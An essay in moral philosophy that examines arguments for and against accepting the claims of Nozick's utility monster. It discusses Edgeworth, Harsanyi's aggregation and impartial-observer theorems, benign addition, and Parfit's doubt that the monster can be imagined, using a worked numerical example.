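# Arguments for accepting the utility monster's claims

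## The utility monster and what it means to accept its claims

A utility monster is an imagined being that gains far more welfare from any resource than others lose by giving it up, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of welfare. If a utility monster existed, that sum would be largest when everyone else handed over whatever the monster could use, including their lives in the extreme case. Chappell (2021) writes in *Negative Utility Monsters* that many consider this a damning counterexample to utilitarianism. Some utilitarians reply that the monster's claims are sound and that the feeling against them is a mistake. The strength of that reply depends on what people would have to accept and on how much the feeling counts as evidence.

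### Nozick's case

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the utility monster in only two sentences, in *Constraints and Animals*, a section of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He wrote that utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw", which he took to be plainly unacceptable.

Nozick's two sentences about the utility monster belong to a longer argument about rights. Earlier in the same chapter, *Moral Constraints and the State*, he distinguishes goals, which are to be achieved as fully as possible, from side constraints, which rule out certain ways of treating people whatever the goal. Someone may go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, and the person who suffers is also the person who benefits. Nozick denies that the same reasoning applies to a society, because a society is made up of separate people, with no larger being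 that bears the loss and receives the benefit. Imposing a loss on one person for the sake of another therefore just uses the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that this is too easy. A utilitarian need not believe in any larger being. She can hold that it is rational to reduce burdens wherever they fall, and that the visit to the dentist is the special case in which the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. The monster is an interesting test for this dispute because it is a real individual who receives the whole benefit. The utilitarian has not invented a beneficiary, yet the people who bear the burdens still get nothing in return.

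Nozick introduces the utility monster while discussing animals. He is examining a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which aims at the greatest total happiness of all living beings but forbids sacrificing a human for anyone else's benefit. Right after describing the monster, whose victims are human, he remarks that people may be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. Humans would then have a role similar to the monster's, and Nozick objects that the position would make animals too subordinate.

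### Welfare, utilitarianism and the total view

*Introduction to Utilitarianism* notes that "utility" and "well-being" are usually other words for welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into hedonist ones (pleasure and the absence of pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (goods such as friendship that benefit a person whether or not she wants them). A utility monster is conceivable on any of these theories, though it is easiest to describe as a creature with enormous pleasures.

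*Types of Utilitarianism* lists four elements that all utilitarian theories share, and each rules out a reason for rejecting the monster's claims. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, so it does not matter in itself that somebody would have to do the killing. Welfarism counts only welfare as good in itself, so rights and equality have no independent weight. Impartiality gives a unit of welfare the same value whoever enjoys it, so we cannot discount the monster's welfare because it is not one of us. Aggregationism adds up the units of welfare, so we cannot reject the monster's claims because it is only one individual.

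The total view, or totalism, is the narrower claim that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, including the welfare of any new beings. *Population Ethics* writes the value of an outcome as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average welfare, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good, at 1,000 each. On the total view, the outcome in which the monster gets everything is better if its gain exceeds everyone else's combined loss.

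But a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that any plausible moral theory ranks outcomes as better and worse, including theories that add side constraints or prerogatives (permissions to give one's own life and projects extra weight). A totalist can therefore think that feeding the monster would make the world better and also that nobody may do it. Switching from total to average welfare does not help much, because when the same beings exist in both outcomes, each total is divided by the same number and the ranking stays the same.

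### A worked example

Suppose 100 people and one monster share a world with 1,000 units of food. Each person holds 10 units, needs all of them to live, and has a welfare of 50. The monster holds nothing and has a welfare of 0, which is neither a good life nor a bad one. Total welfare is 100 × 50 = 5,000. Now suppose the monster gains 10 units of welfare from every unit of food it receives. If it gets all 1,000 units, the people die and their welfare falls to 0, but total welfare rises to 10,000.

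The monster has to gain only slightly more from each unit of food than the people do for it to get everything, although Nozick wrote of enormously greater gains. Giving it all 1,000 units produces more than the people's total welfare of 5,000 as soon as it gains more than 5 per unit, the rate at which the people turn their own food into welfare (50 divided by 10). At 4.9 per unit the monster should get nothing, but at 5.1 the total is 5,100, and a hundred people should die for a net improvement of 100, the amount of welfare two of them had between them.

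There is also no natural point at which to stop. Once k people have given up their shares, the sum is 50 × (100 − k) + 100 × k, or 5,000 + 50k, so each death adds 50. This depends on the monster's gain per unit staying constant. If that gain dropped below 5 after 400 units, the sum would be largest with 60 people still alive. A light tax, however, would be disastrous, because taking a single unit from each person would kill all of them and bring the monster only 1,000.

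### Four degrees of acceptance

"Accepting the monster's claims" can mean quite different things, which come in rising order of cost:

1. The monster's gain makes the outcome better.
2. The monster should get resources that nobody owns.
3. People should hand over resources that they hold.
4. People should give up their lives.

Full acceptance means accepting all four, with no limit on how much the monster may take. Partial acceptance means accepting only some, or accepting them only up to a limit. Utilitarianism in its usual maximizing form requires full acceptance, while the total view by itself requires only the judgement about the outcome.

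In the worked example, handing over food means dying, because nobody has any to spare. It is easy to construct cases where the two are separate. If each person had 12 units instead of 10, and the two extra units added only a little comfort, the people could give the monster 200 units, worth 2,000 to it, without anyone dying. Or if a crate of 10 units belonging to nobody washed up on the beach, the monster would gain 100 from it, while the people would gain perhaps 20.

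The case for the monster is easiest to make with the crate. "It will do the most good there" is a strong argument when no one has a prior claim, although someone could grant that the outcome would be better and still hold that everybody is owed an equal share of what nobody owns. The argument is weaker against people who grew the food or received it under a promise, since they can answer that the good it would do elsewhere does not cancel their claim. Even if they think they should share their surplus anyway, they have not agreed to die, because they would still have a life to lead after giving up the surplus but not after giving up the ten units. Getting from the crate to the deaths requires a further premise at each step, unless someone already accepts utilitarianism, the theory under test, which holds that people ought always to do whatever produces the greatest total good.

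Whether anyone may force the people to make the sacrifice is a separate question. Nozick's constraints forbid using people without their consent, so they would allow a hundred people to volunteer.

### The objection special to the monster

Much of what people dislike about the case has little to do with the monster. Chappell separates two familiar complaints, that utilitarianism demands too much sacrifice and that it permits violating some people's rights to benefit others, and notes that many other examples would illustrate them too. The remaining objection is that it seems absurd for one beneficiary's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined.

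Changing the worked example shows whether someone holds this further objection. Suppose the monster is replaced with 200 ordinary patients, each of whom would live at a welfare of 50 on five units of food. Feeding them instead of the original 100 people also produces a total welfare of 10,000, and the 100 people still die. Readers who find this just as bad are objecting to the sacrifice, while those who find it noticeably less bad are reacting to a single creature getting everything.

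Chappell isolates the objection by first asking about resources that have not yet gone to anyone, so that nobody has to give up a possession or a life. This is sensible, but it limits what an answer can achieve. If he is right that one being's interests can outweigh everyone else's, the monster has a good claim to unallocated resources such as the crate on the beach. Its claim to people's own food would still face objections about demandingness and rights.

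### How an intuition counts as evidence

The case against the monster rests on an intuition. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist, 2020) describes an intuition as a state in which a claim simply seems true, immediately and without our deciding that it is. If a dish seems to contain chili when we taste it, that is some reason to believe that it does. Rosenqvist argues that moral intuitions work the same way. The reason they give is defeasible, meaning that other information can weaken or remove it.

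He puts the objection into a general form: if utilitarianism is true, a certain act is obligatory; the act is not obligatory; therefore utilitarianism is false. In his version, Tim can use his resources to give some pleasure to a thousand humans or much more pleasure to one non-human creature. Utilitarianism obliges Tim to give the creature everything, but intuitively he has no such obligation. This intuition supports only the second premise, while the first follows from the theory and the stipulation that the creature would gain more.

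Tim's case is milder than Nozick's, since the resources are already at his disposal and nobody is fed to the monster. The intuition that it is permissible for Tim to help the humans counts against utilitarianism but not against the total view, which doesn't imply anything about what Tim must do. Evidence against the total view would have to be the intuition that the outcome is no better when the creature gets the resources, which is probably weaker than the intuition about feeding people to a monster.

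A utilitarian who wants to discredit the intuition, and not merely outweigh it, will often use a debunking argument, which claims that the intuition comes from an unreliable source and so is weak evidence. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to the truth, as when someone settles a question by flipping a coin. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified.

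The causal premise requires more than an off-track influence on a belief, because every belief has some irrelevant influence in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, and that does not count against relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that nothing responsive to the truth could have contributed to it. FitzPatrick (2017) argues in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* that we cannot tell whether someone holds a moral belief because of mere causes or because she has recognized a good reason unless we assess the reason, which means doing ethics. If she refuses to sacrifice the hundred because each of them has only one life, an account of how her ancestors evolved does not rebut that reason.

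Kahane stresses that even a successful debunking argument is purely negative. It removes a reason to think the sacrifice is wrong but provides no reason to think it is right.

Rosenqvist proposes that a fair defence of utilitarianism may give reasons to distrust particular intuitions but may not discredit intuitions wholesale, because the case for utilitarianism rests on some of them. These include the intuitions that pain is bad and that a doctor who can save either one patient or five should save the five. Rosenqvist is a utilitarian himself, and he applies this rule to other utilitarians. He rejects Joshua Greene and Peter Singer's attempt to dismiss the horror of hands-on violence as an evolved reflex, partly because many intuitions that utilitarians trust also have evolutionary explanations. Dismissing the monster as far-fetched raises a similar problem, since the doctor's choice is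 also unusual.

### In what order to judge

Anyone judging the reply should first establish what degree of acceptance is at issue, because it is easy to mistake an argument about the crate for one about killing. The reasons in the monster's favour come next, because without them the intuition has nothing to outweigh.

The next step is to examine the intuition itself. It makes sense to ask first whether people have pictured the monster as described, which Derek Parfit doubted anyone could do. If they have pictured some other creature, they have no intuition about the monster and there is nothing to debunk. If they have pictured it correctly, they may still misjudge large quantities or favour their own species. It is only fair to ask the same two questions about the intuitions that support utilitarianism. Whatever remains of the intuition can then be weighed against the reasons for accepting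 the monster's claims, separately for the outcome, the crate, the people's own food and their lives. The practical questions can wait until then. They concern beings of this kind that somebody might one day build, neutrally called super-beneficiaries.

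## Reasons to accept: impartiality, choice under risk and the sum of welfare

The idea that resources should go to whoever gets the most welfare out of them is much older than Nozick's monster. The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth worked it out mathematically, as a serious account of who should have what, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, an 1879 article that he reprinted with slight changes in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881).

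### Edgeworth on capacity for pleasure

Edgeworth defined one individual as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from the same amount of means (chiefly wealth), and also more from the same small addition to it. A utility monster is an extreme case of such an individual. To compare different people's pleasures, Edgeworth used the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as his unit and counted it as equal for everyone. He also assumed that pleasure rises more and more slowly as wealth increases.

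He then imagined handing out wealth bit by bit, after everyone has the minimum needed to reach zero happiness. The first bit goes to one of the most capable, who gains most from it. The next goes to another of the most capable, because the first recipient would now gain less. Once this group has so much that another bit would do more for someone slightly less capable, the next group begins to receive too. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and the more capable end up with larger ones.

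Edgeworth's view is milder than sacrificing everyone to a monster because of his assumptions about humans. He thought that no surplus of refined pleasures could make up for severe physical want, so in a famine even people with unequal capacities for pleasure should get equal shares. In the worked example, by contrast, the monster gains as much from its thousandth unit of food as from its first, and starvation lowers each person's welfare by only 50. Edgeworth also expected people with a great capacity for pleasure to have a great capacity for work, and he wanted them to work so much more that they ended up more tired than everyone else, whereas nobody expects the monster to work.

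Edgeworth's conclusions about population were harsher. He held that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and those below it none, and he allowed that the happiness of some of the lower classes might be sacrificed to that of the higher. In *Mathematical Psychics* he treated supposed differences in capacity as a utilitarian basis for "the privilege of man above brute, of civilised above savage", and for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He had very little evidence for these differences. He relied on the generalization that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and admitted that some applications of his theory depended on supposed rather than ascertained differences.

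The British economist Lionel Robbins saw how hard it is to argue with such claims. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he recalled the story of a Brahmin who heard an explanation of Bentham's utilitarianism and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not think economics could refute him. He still wanted to compare people's welfare, despite his reputation for rejecting such comparisons. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes him as finding most political calculations that treat people as unequal "morally revolting". He asked only that economists recognize equal capacity for satisfaction as an ethical assumption from outside their science.

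It is sensible to assume that humans have equal capacities for welfare, but this doesn't settle the monster's case, because the monster has a greater capacity by definition. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* traces the slogan in its title, which Mill attributed to Bentham, through Edgeworth to Pigou. The slogan doesn't settle the case either. If it means that equal amounts of happiness count equally, it supports the monster's claim. The obvious fault in the Brahmin's argument is its factual premise that he has a greater capacity for happiness, but that premise is true of the monster by stipulation. The history still gives us good reason to demand strong evidence from any real being, or its owner, that claims an exceptional capacity for welfare.

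### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Edgeworth assumed that we should add up the pleasures of different people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare assumed this too, and that the economist John Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for it. The monster's case depends on adding, because only a sum allows one enormous gain to exceed a hundred ordinary losses.

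Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, starts from choices under risk. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, gives every outcome a number, its utility, and values a prospect by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results. A ranking of prospects fits this theory if it satisfies four axioms:

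- Any two prospects are comparable.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change which of them is better.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the matter.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for a given individual satisfies the axioms, whichever individual we pick. The moral ranking of prospects satisfies them too. And the two kinds of ranking are connected by a principle called Ex-Ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that we can write the moral value of any outcome as a weighted sum of individual utilities,

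W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so it has utility 0.6. For Bob, a strawberry has utility 0.5. These numbers are only for illustration. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. How good is it if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

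1. Let w be the moral value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, Bob has a coconut whatever happens, so by Ex-Ante Pareto only Ann's view matters. For her the apple is worth a 60% chance of the banana, and the moral value is 0.6w.
2. Let v be the moral value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5v.
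3. Now toss a coin. Under one arrangement, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. Under another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple under both arrangements, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Since neither arrangement is better for anyone, they are equally good.
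4. If x is the value we are looking for, the arrangement in which they win together is worth half of x. The arrangement in which they win separately is worth half of 0.6w + 0.5v. Therefore x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

The coin tosses are the most questionable part of the proof. When Ann and Bob win separately, one always ends up with a coconut while the other enjoys a favourite fruit, which never happens when they win or lose together. An egalitarian might well prefer that they win or lose together, even though this is no better for Ann or for Bob. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto principles about prospects. So a reader who accepts the proof has already given up the view that equality matters over and above what each person gets.

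She has not yet accepted the monster's claims, because the theorem does not determine the weights. Let each person in the worked example have a utility of 1 with food and 0 without it, and let the monster have 1 if it gets all 1,000 units and 0 if it gets none. These scales are legitimate because the choice of unit is arbitrary. If all the weights are equal, the total is 100 when the people keep their food and 1 when the monster takes it. The monster wins only if its weight is more than 100 times a person's, and none of Harsanyi's three assumptions implies that it is.

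To reach an unweighted sum of welfare, we need two more assumptions. The first is that welfare is comparable between individuals, so that it makes sense to say the monster would gain 200 times what each person would lose (10,000 against 50). The second is what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. A human at 10,000 and a monster at 50 would be as good as the reverse. Everyone's utility then lies on a single scale and nobody gets a special weight. Greaves accepts the criticism that without something like these assumptions, Harsanyi has established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

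 Impartiality therefore rules out cancelling the monster's advantage with a weight of 1/200.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other main argument, first published in 1953, assumes impartiality. One outcome is better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A sympathetic observer judges each life by the tastes of the person living it.

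In the worked example, the observer has a 1 in 101 chance of being each party. If the people keep their food, she has a 100 in 101 chance of a welfare of 50 and a 1 in 101 chance of being the unfed monster, with a welfare of 0. Her expected welfare is 5,000/101, or about 49.5. If the monster gets the food, she has a 1 in 101 chance of a welfare of 10,000, and her expected welfare is about 99.0. An observer who maximizes expected welfare therefore feeds the monster, although this gives her a 100 in 101 chance of dying.

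Most people would surely refuse that gamble, and even moderate caution is enough reason to refuse it. Suppose the observer's utility is her welfare raised to some power p, where p = 1 means she is indifferent to risk. She prefers to feed the monster only if 200 to the power p is more than 100, so p must be above about 0.87. John Rawls thought that people choosing in ignorance should not use probabilities at all and should pick the option whose worst position is best. That rule yields a tie, because somebody ends up at 0 either way. Breaking the tie in favour of the hundred people requires a further rule that compares the next-worst positions.

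In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) questions earlier steps in the argument. He thinks that neither Harsanyi's move from impartiality to ignorance of who one is, nor his move from that ignorance to an equal chance of being anyone, is logically compelling. The second move relies on the old and much criticized principle that complete ignorance means equal probabilities.

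Mongin also contrasts Harsanyi with the economist William Vickrey, whose observer does not know what income she will have but keeps her own preferences. A human observer who keeps her human appetite would get little from 1,000 units of food, and she would never give up a nearly certain life for a small chance of them. The monster's case therefore requires Harsanyi's observer, who must judge what it is like to be the monster and enjoy the food as it does. Different observers must also reach the same judgement, and Mongin argues that Harsanyi does not adequately defend this. He concludes that the theorem can take the argument only part of the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.

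### Utility legions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the aggregation theorem matters in practice because of what he calls utility legions. A utility legion is a group so large that its combined interests can outweigh everything else, even though no member gains an unusual amount. His examples include the many poor people who could use a bednet against malaria, animals on factory farms, and future people.

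His argument starts from the claim, which most people accept, that sparing one child a case of malaria is worth some small cost to a richer person. For some number K, the richer person would be better off facing a 1 in K chance of a disaster than paying that cost for certain. So sparing the child is also worth a 1 in K chance of the disaster. If there are K such children and we spare one at random, each has a 1 in K chance of being spared. Each has the same chance if we instead run a gamble that spares all of them with probability 1 in K and otherwise spares none. The gamble is just as good for every child, so it too is worth a 1 in K chance of the disaster. If we cancel the probabilities on both sides, sparing all K children is worth a certain disaster for the richer person.

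The same reasoning works for a monster if some gain is so large that a 1 in K chance of it would be better for the monster than a small gain for certain. This requires us to assume that a single being can gain that much, whereas the argument for legions requires only enough members, and the world has plenty of children at risk of malaria. Karnofsky regards monsters as an almost entirely theoretical problem.

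Karnofsky has reservations that also apply to the monster. He worries that helping a legion or a monster may lack the reciprocity that ordinary morality involves. He also points out that Ex-Ante Pareto makes morality depend only on how well off each person ends up. If it is better for a useful object that two people find to go to the one who gains more from it, then it is also better to break a promise when the resulting levels of welfare are nearly the same. Karnofsky is more confident that breaking promises is wrong than that it usually has bad consequences, so he relies on the theorem mainly for choices such as charitable giving, where no prior obligation applies. That would cover the crate on the beach, but not food that people hold under a promise.

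### Whether utility measures welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem may not add up welfare, which is what utilitarians want to add up. The utilities in the theorem are numbers derived from each person's preferences among gambles. They must rank outcomes in the same order as that person's welfare, but they need not be proportional to it.

In the worked example, if utility is the square root of welfare, total utility is 100 × √50, or about 707, when the hundred people keep their food, and √10,000, or 100, when the monster gets it all. Taking everyone's food is then far worse than taking none, even though all of Harsanyi's assumptions hold. (One person's share would still go to the monster, because the monster starts at 0 and its first ten units of food add more utility than the person loses. The total becomes 99 × √50 + √100, or about 710.) Giving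 the monster everything would be better than giving it nothing only if it gained more than 500 units of welfare per unit of food, instead of more than 5. Ranking outcomes this way is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism. They argue that it still poses a challenge to prioritarians, because it ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions must also hold that a moderate amount of welfare for certain is better for a person than an even chance of double that amount or nothing. This does not seem a serious problem, since many people already believe it. The case for utilitarianism also requires showing that risk-neutrality about welfare is correct. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk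 suggest that if everybody must share one attitude to risk, as the theorem with impartiality implies, neutrality stands out because it is symmetric. This lends neutrality some support, but is unlikely to persuade someone who has just considered a gamble with a 100 in 101 chance of dying.

Greaves argues, more radically, that before decision theory, words like "welfare" did not refer to any one exact quantity. Similarly, if one box is "twice the size" of another, it might have twice the height or twice the volume, and there is no fact about which is meant until we choose a measure. If she is right, Harsanyi's dispute with Sen is largely about words, because Harsanyi chose to measure welfare by gambles, and on that measure his utilities are welfare.

 

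This reply supports Harsanyi's theorem more than it supports the monster's claims. If gambles define the welfare scale, a welfare of 10,000 means that a gamble that gives a 1 in 200 chance of the monster's life, and otherwise a welfare of 0, is exactly as good as the certainty of a human life at 50. Someone who finds that incredible can accept Harsanyi's theorem and doubt that such a monster could exist.

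### The separateness of persons

Nozick's complaint that a society is not one large person has a precedent in Bentham. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him as writing that "one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness", and that we might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the theorem begins with separate people and derives the sum as a conclusion. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe Ex-Ante Pareto as an expression of ethical individualism, because it makes moral value depend only on what is good for each individual, not on any further interests of a state or society.

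If a lottery decided which of the 101 parties would be the monster, feeding the winner would raise everyone's expected welfare from 49.5 to 99.0. If expected welfare measures how good a prospect is, Ex-Ante Pareto then makes feeding the winner better. The possible results differ only in who wins, so by impartiality they are all equally good, and each must be as good as the lottery itself. This argument does not fully answer the actual hundred people, who can object that a chance of a gain would have been some compensation for the risk of death, and that they had no such chance.

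To object to the ranking of outcomes, the people who lose out to the monster have to reject one of the premises. They could deny that the moral ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967, or deny Ex-Ante Pareto. Or they could accept that the outcome is better and object only to what others do to them to bring it about.

The problem remains without probabilities. Harsanyi also used a theorem, first proved by Marcus Fleming in 1952, that replaces them with a principle of separability. Under this principle, if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two individuals, which is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. In the worked example, this means that taking the last survivor's food for the monster is no worse than taking the first victim's, provided the monster's starting point is the same. Anyone who thinks it matters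 whether other humans are still alive, apart from the effects on the survivor, will reject the principle.

### Benign addition and the repugnant conclusion

A different argument for the total view comes from comparing populations of different sizes. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that, for any world full of very happy people, a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit wanted to avoid it. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that it is true, using three worlds:

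| World | Population and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the new people have lives worth living. Huemer calls this the Benign Addition Principle, and supports it by pointing out that everyone who would exist in either world has self-interested reason to prefer A+. Z is better than A+ because the same people have higher total and average welfare, distributed more equally. Anyone who denies this has to think that equality makes things worse, which almost nobody does. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

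An egalitarian might object to A+ because it introduces a large inequality. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), replies that the worse-off people would not otherwise have existed and are glad to be alive, so they have no complaint. Huemer adds that the feeling against Z may come from biases such as our poor grasp of large numbers.

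Huemer takes the argument to suggest that, as far as welfare goes, one world is better than another whenever its total is larger. That principle would favour feeding the monster, but the three steps do not establish it. They show that a larger population with a larger and more equally shared total can be better than a smaller population with a high average. Feeding the monster raises the total by making the distribution much less equal, and no step covers that. Benign addition supports creating a monster when this leaves nobody worse off, but it does not support taking a hundred people's food to feed one.

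The square-root version of prioritarianism ranks Z above A+ and A+ above A, with scores of about 173 million, 109 million and 10 million, so its ranking of all three worlds matches Huemer's. Tännsjö likewise notes that prioritarian total views imply the repugnant conclusion. Yet the square-root version still ranks the hundred people keeping their food above the monster taking everything. Someone can therefore accept Huemer's whole argument and still refuse to accept the monster's claims in full.

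The missing premise is that equality has no value in itself and that a unit of welfare matters equally at every level. Huemer has defended the claim about equality elsewhere. Given this premise, an outcome with the monster at 10,000 and a hundred people at 0 is as good as one with 101 beings at about 99.0 each. The outcome in which the people keep their food is only as good as one with 101 beings at about 49.5 each. These are the same figures the impartial observer faced, so a reader who refused her gamble has no new reason to accept the result.

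Even a successful argument of this kind shows only which outcome is better. Tännsjö further assumes that we ought to produce the better of two worlds if we can do so without violating any constraint, such as one against killing innocent beings or breaking promises. This assumption would not justify killing anyone for the monster unless the constraint against killing is mistaken, and neither Harsanyi's theorems nor benign addition provides an argument that it is.

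## Checking whether the monster has been imagined as described

A reader who pictures a creature that gets much less out of the food than the monster would may be right that nobody should die for that creature, and utilitarians would agree.

### A life millions of times better than ours

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how good the monster's life would have to be for Nozick's objection to work. Suppose the world's several billion people live on starvation rations and everything else goes to the monster. A small fraction of its resources would relieve all that misery, so this distribution produces the most welfare only if the monster's life is millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit asks us to compare the life of the luckiest person we know with a life a million times as much worth living. The gap would resemble the one between our lives at their best and the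 life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. He thinks we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way", and that this casts doubt on the example.

Parfit also calls the monster a deep impossibility, meaning that it could exist only if the laws of nature, including human nature, were very different. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, objects that this overlooks monsters that are merely possible, which a moral theory still has to deal with. But Parfit grants that even a deep impossibility can partly test a moral principle, and he claims only "some force" for his own reply. Two years later, Parfit (1986) went further in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, saying that the monster is not a good objection to the total view because we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine.

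The figure of millions comes from weighing the monster against billions of people, and it shrinks as their number falls. In the worked example, the monster outweighs the hundred people once its welfare passes 5,000, a hundred times the welfare of one person. To outweigh a single person, who gives up ten units of food and dies, it has to gain only slightly more than 50. At its stipulated rate it gains 100, which makes its life twice as good as the life it replaces, and most people can imagine that. So Parfit's reply, though strong against a monster that consumes humanity, is weak when the monster consumes only one person.

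### What the reply takes away

If Parfit is right, our horror at the large case is poor evidence that feeding the monster is wrong. But his reply, like a successful debunking argument, gives no evidence that feeding it is right. Parfit says only that utilitarians might say that if we could really imagine such a life, we might not find Nozick persuasive. He suggests that in the presence of a god-like being, our belief in our right to equality with it might waver, just as we do not think that lower animals have a right to equality with us. But this is a guess about how we would react to something we cannot imagine, and someone who fully grasped the monster's joy might still refuse to die for it.

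A totalist who used the comparison with oysters to argue for the monster would have to give up totalism. Later in the book, Parfit finds it plausible that no amount of the value in the lives of oysters or pigs could equal the value in the life of Socrates. If the monster's life compared to ours as Socrates's compares to an oyster's, the monster would outweigh any number of humans. But this conclusion depends on a difference in kind, which the total view rules out by putting all welfare on a single scale and adding it up.

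Being unable to imagine the monster's life also weakens some of the reasons for accepting its claims. Harsanyi's impartial observer has to know what it is like to be the monster. If nobody can imagine that, nobody can say what she would prefer, and her calculation of expected welfare only repeats the stipulated numbers. Measuring welfare by gambles has the same problem, because we cannot judge a gamble on the monster's life if we have no idea what that life is like. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is less affected, because its assumptions are general and people can assess them by thinking about ordinary goods such as bananas and coconuts.

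Some utilitarians go further and suspect that such a being is impossible in principle. Chappell thinks it plausible that there is an upper limit to how well off anyone can be. If so, Nozick's case fails, but there is also no monster whose claims anyone could accept.

### Reasoning about what nobody can picture

People often reason soundly about things they cannot picture. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided polygon clearly enough to tell it from one with 999 sides, yet its angles are easy to calculate. Rosenqvist distinguishes imagining a sight, sound or feeling (sensory imagination) from only supposing that something is true (propositional imagination). He takes Parfit to mean the sensory kind, since anyone can suppose that a life is a million times better than ours.

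Supposing that the monster exists is enough to work out what utilitarianism implies, because 10,000 is more than 5,000 whatever the monster's life feels like. But it may not be enough to give us a trustworthy intuition about whether the implication is acceptable. Rosenqvist argues that, other things being equal, moral intuitions are more trustworthy when we have sensorily imagined what matters morally in the case. A prison guard who imagines the fear and loneliness of solitary confinement can better judge whether to impose it than a guard who merely knows the same facts. Rosenqvist admits that this helps little with the monster case, because the monster's pleasures are too intense to imagine, and concludes that cases we can imagine more easily should count for more when we evaluate moral theories.

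Trying harder to picture the case may even make the problem worse. We can picture a starving person quite well, so the effort makes the hundred people more vivid, while the monster remains only a number to us. Rosenqvist finds a similar imbalance in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a man in terrible pain in a television transmitter room, whose rescue would interrupt a broadcast to millions of viewers. Rosenqvist concedes that imagining the man's pain strengthens the intuition against utilitarianism, but thinks such cases are poor tests because nobody can imagine the millions of small disappointments.

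Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, replies to Parfit that we may be unable to grasp how good the monster's life is, but we can still grasp that no amount of goodness would be enough. Parfit later used the same kind of argument himself. Defenders of the repugnant conclusion often say that we resist it because we cannot imagine very large numbers. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, replies that we still understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be enough.

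Whether this answer works for the monster depends on where the belief comes from. Someone might picture better and better creatures, find that none deserves the sacrifice, and conclude that no creature could. If everything she pictured stayed within roughly human limits, she has generalized from the wrong cases. But she might instead have a reason that does not depend on amounts, such as that each of the hundred has only one life. Then she doesn't need to picture anything, and a utilitarian has to answer her reason rather than fault her imagination. A difference between the monster and a huge population also favours Parfit. The population repeats a kind of life that we can imagine, whereas the monster's extra welfare, if it comes from intensity, does not repeat anything we know.

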